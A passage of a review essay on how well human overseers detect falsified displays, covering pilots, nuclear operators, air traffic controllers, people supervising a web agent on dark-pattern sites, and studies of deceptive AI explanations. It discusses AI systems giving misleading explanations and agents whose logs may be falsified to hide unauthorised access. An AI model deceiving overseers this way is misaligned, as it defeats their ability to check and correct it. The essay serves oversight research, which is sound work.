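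Over both flights, attacked pilots made 9 wrong turns in 20 and the others made 3 in 22 (p = 0.04), but this calculation treats each pilot's two flights as if different people had flown them. The attacked pilots were also far more experienced, averaging about 6,060 flight hours compared with 950 for the others. Their experience should, if anything, have helped them navigate, but it might have affected how they rated their workload and trust.

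### Did the warning reduce the harm?

Gontar and colleagues conclude that a warning seems to moderate several effects of the attack. The attack raised workload by only about 5 points when pilots had a warning, compared with 25 points when they had none. However, 13 points of that 20-point difference arose because the false warning made normal flights harder. The warning reduced the workload of attacked pilots by only 7 points, and this reduction was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which ignores the possibility that the warning increased workload. The warning had no reliable effect on trust.

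The false warning also reduced the time that pilots spent looking at the basic flying instruments, from 60% to 39%. That is almost as large a drop as the one associated with the attack. (The paper's results give this difference as significant, with p = 0.024, but its discussion calls it non-significant.)

The effect on turns is even less clear. True warnings were associated with three fewer wrong turns and false warnings with three more, but neither difference was significant. If we take the figures at face value, a true warning prevents 0.30 wrong turns per flight and a false one causes 0.27, so about 48% of warnings would have to be true for them to prevent as many wrong turns as they cause. If only 1 in 100 were true, they would cause about 90 wrong turns for every one they prevented.

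The warning was deliberately vague, and a better one might do less harm. Pilots said they wanted to know which components the attack had affected and what the consequences might be. Gontar and colleagues recommend alarms that name the affected system, indicate how certain the threat is and suggest responses. They did not test such an alarm, and indicating certainty did not solve the problem of false alerts in Colcombe's work.

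### Noticing a fault without suspecting an attack

*Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) describes a Norwegian pilot study with a similar result. In a simulated nuclear control room, an attack raised the steam pressure and froze the pressure readings to hide the change. The operator knew how the reactor normally behaves and realised that something was wrong, but did not suspect an attack. When told that there might be one, the operator began to doubt some of the other information on display.

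That doubt was reasonable, but an operator still has to run the plant, and each reading she rejects leaves her with less information. Nystad does not report how many of the doubted readings were correct, so we can't tell whether the operator got better at spotting false readings or just doubted more readings overall.

In a later simulator study, summarised in *The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023), eight nuclear operators each worked alone through four runs with faults that could have been technical or malicious. Before the last two runs, they were warned of a possible cyber incident. The warning made no significant difference to their workload, confidence or understanding of the situation. Three operators raised the possibility of an attack, in a total of four runs, all after the warning. The warning may have prompted them to consider an attack, but they had also had more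 practice by then.

Nystad also reports interviews with 20 operators and managers from nuclear plants in the United States and Sweden. They said they would investigate any abnormal reading but would generally assume a technical failure first. Some would suspect something else if, for example, several unrelated systems failed or a mouse pointer moved by itself. Assuming a technical failure is sensible when such failures are much more common than attacks, but an attacker who falsifies one reading plausibly causes neither of those signs.

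Five licensed Norwegian air traffic controllers were slow to suspect an attack in an online exercise with increasingly odd radar pictures. In the third of four scenarios, three aircraft had clearly wrong altitudes, but nobody suspected an attack. The controllers suspected one only in the last scenario, in which aircraft jumped back to earlier positions, one aircraft appeared twice, and a message from the intruders eventually appeared on the radar picture. Once they understood that someone malicious was involved, they tried to enable the aircraft to land without their help.

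This exercise was less realistic than a working radar screen. It used still pictures, and people played the pilots and answered the controllers' questions (Simensen, Toppe and Jørgensen, 2023, *Lessons learned from performing cyber-security research on critical infrastructures*). Controllers therefore couldn't see an aircraft start to move implausibly, which might have made them suspicious sooner.

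### Making the plant safe before finding the cause

A person may not need to identify tampering to respond safely. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019, Sandia National Laboratories) describes a pilot study with two licensed operators in a simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. The operators had a combined 60 years of experience and completed ten scenarios over three days, according to a talk with the same title (Adams, 2019).

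The researchers analysed six scenarios in which the reactor was losing coolant through valves that had opened abnormally or a relief valve stuck open. In four of them, some indicators falsely showed normal conditions. The core had enough cooling every time. The operators noticed that some indicators did not respond correctly to their actions, and in one scenario they joked that it might be a cyber-attack. But they explained that their job was to follow procedures until the plant was stable, and that diagnosis came later.

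It's hard to say how much credit the operators deserve, because the simulator's automatic safety systems sometimes acted before they did. Workload and self-rated performance did not differ significantly between true and false displays, but with a single crew, only a very large difference could have been detected. The scenarios with true displays also came first, when the operators were still struggling to find the right panels. The two operators worked without the rest of a normal crew or anyone who could check equipment elsewhere in the plant, so they lacked a source of independent information that real operators have.

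Following a procedure first is still a promising approach, because a good procedure can keep a plant safe whether the cause is a broken sensor or an intruder. But operators choose a procedure based on alarms and readings, so a false display might lead them to the wrong one. Adams planned to study this next. Gontar and colleagues similarly warn that an attacker who knows the procedures could use them to control pilots' actions, much as the false collision alerts did in the Oxford simulator.

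### Can training help?

In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, a study in Malmö, Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026) tried to teach eight experienced Swedish controllers to recognise attacks. The controllers completed a practice run and two measured runs of 25 minutes each. Six kinds of attack could occur, such as a duplicate aircraft, a false altitude or an aircraft that stood still for a few seconds. Controllers had a short briefing before the first measured run and watched a training video before the second. They earned points for identifying attacks quickly and lost points for missing or misidentifying them.

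The average score rose from −391 to −199, and seven of the eight controllers improved. The difference was significant, but nobody repeated the task without the video, so the controllers may have improved through practice alone. Every score was still below zero. After the second measured run, controllers rated their confidence in identifying malicious aircraft at 1.88 out of 4 on average.

The scores also combine missed attacks with wrong reports, so they don't show whether controllers became better at telling attacks from normal traffic or more willing to report them. Wrong reports may have been common. Controllers lost at most 100 points for each mistake, and the researchers divided the total by the number of attacks. If the published description of the scoring is complete, an average of −391 requires about four penalties per attack, more than missed attacks alone could produce.

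In the simulator, controllers knew that attacks would occur, and each aircraft had a 30% or 40% chance of being involved in one. At work, they might go a whole career without seeing such an attack. One participant said it was hard to stay vigilant for something that almost never happens. Another said that the equipment at work, unlike the simulator, could help distinguish a pilot's mistake from an attack, so the training may have left out the most useful check.

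### Watching an agent on a misleading website

AI agents that use websites can encounter displays designed to mislead them. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), examines dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate people into choices such as sharing personal data. The researchers built 16 mock websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two participants each did the tasks on eight of the sites themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on the other eight. They watched a recording of Operator's work, which they could pause. They approved the work by letting the recording continue and rejected it by skipping the task.

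According to the paper's text, supervision improved avoidance on 14 of the 16 tasks, but the table shows an improvement on 10, no change on four where everyone already succeeded, and a decline on two. On average across the tasks, participants avoided 72% of the dark patterns when working alone and 85% when supervising.

Much of that success may be due to the agent. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the dark patterns and paused to ask for confirmation on the other five. On those five, where human judgement mattered most, participants avoided the dark pattern an average of 54% of the time when supervising and 33% when working alone. Only 10 to 12 people did each task in each condition, so these figures are rough.

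Participants avoided more dark patterns when supervising an agent than when working alone, even though they noticed slightly fewer. They said they had noticed none in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues explain that supervisors often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. In Grazioli's terms, activation was enough for them to act, even without the right hypothesis. But this works only if the agent's behaviour looks odd. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed misleading claims about the others.

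The interface showed the agent's plan as text beside a live view of its actions. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions, while 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. The second channel therefore competed for their visual attention without giving them an independent check on the website. The recordings of the agent's actions were accurate, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone falsifies the monitoring display itself.

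### Explanations designed to mislead

An AI system's explanation of its own decisions can also be a false display. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) ran an early test of this with experts in law and criminal justice. They built a program that used race and gender, among other things, to predict which defendants were too risky to release on bail. They generated an explanation that left out race and gender and emphasised factors the experts considered relevant, such as previous jail time. Experts were 9.8 times as likely to trust the program when they saw this explanation as when they saw its actual rules.

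The explanation could mislead them while still closely matching the program's decisions, because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation that matches every decision can be misleading. An overseer who compared such an explanation with the decisions would find no conflict, just as the obvious check misses silent defects in agents' code. She could learn more by changing one factor at a time, for example by giving the job-application agent two applications that differ only in the applicant's gender.

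*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested misleading explanations on a much larger scale, with 1,192 participants. They rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict and then revised their ratings. About half rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. Half of the verdicts were deceptive.

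A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The deceptive explanations were not necessarily more convincing, because someone who already believes a true headline can't raise her rating much when an honest explanation supports it, but she can lower it a lot when a deceptive one contradicts it. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

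People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading one. When an explanation did not support its conclusion, people believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, but there was no reliable difference for true headlines. An overseer might similarly doubt a claim that the agent stayed within its task if the reason given is that it finished on time. She would get no such clue from a logical explanation based on a false log. Participants in this experiment had no independent record to consult, so it did not test how well they would have used one.

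### Believing a false display or rejecting a true one

How strong the evidence of tampering should be before an overseer acts depends on the cost of each error. Suppose that acting on a suspicion costs *A* if the display was true, that ignoring it costs *H* if the display was false, and that acting in time prevents all of that harm. She should act when the probability that the display is false is greater than

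*A* / (*A* + *H*)

For instance, a payroll leak might do as much harm as losing 200 hours of work. If pausing the agent takes one hour, the overseer should pause it when the probability is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. If throwing out the shortlist and starting again takes 40 hours, she should do so only when the probability is above 40/240, or about 17%. A single unexplained mismatch may therefore be enough to justify a pause even if it is not enough to conclude that someone has tampered with the log.

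Pilots and controllers can't pause an aircraft, and rejecting a true display can be as dangerous as believing a false one. Hagl and colleagues consider the risk of dismissing a real aircraft as fake too high to leave the decision to an automatic filter. The safest response works whether the display is true or false. For example, a controller who suspects that an aircraft is fake can still keep other traffic away from it, though this causes some delay.

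The display could help the overseer by showing her exactly what disagrees. She can test a specific warning such as "The log shows no access to payroll, but the server shows one at 14:05", while a vague one such as "your systems may be compromised" gives her a reason to doubt everything. The display could also list the other channels that depend on the suspect log, so that she knows which channels she can still use. The cockpit and control-room studies make this design attractive, but none of them compared a specific warning with a vague one.

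She also needs a procedure for what to do next. The nuclear operators Nystad interviewed had no procedures for cyber incidents and would have used their ordinary ones. He recommends guidance that lists an attack as a possible cause and tells operators whom to inform. For the job-application agent, the overseer might pause it with a control that doesn't rely on the agent's software, save both records, and ask someone with server access to look for edits. The company would need to rehearse this with its security staff, because Nystad found that control-room and security staff had different priorities and lacked a common language.

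Training should give overseers practice in both catching attacks and accepting true records. If every mismatch in an exercise comes from an attack, trainees can score well by reporting them all. Exercises could include clock differences, file previews and long stretches in which nothing is wrong, with separate scores for missed attacks and rejected true records.
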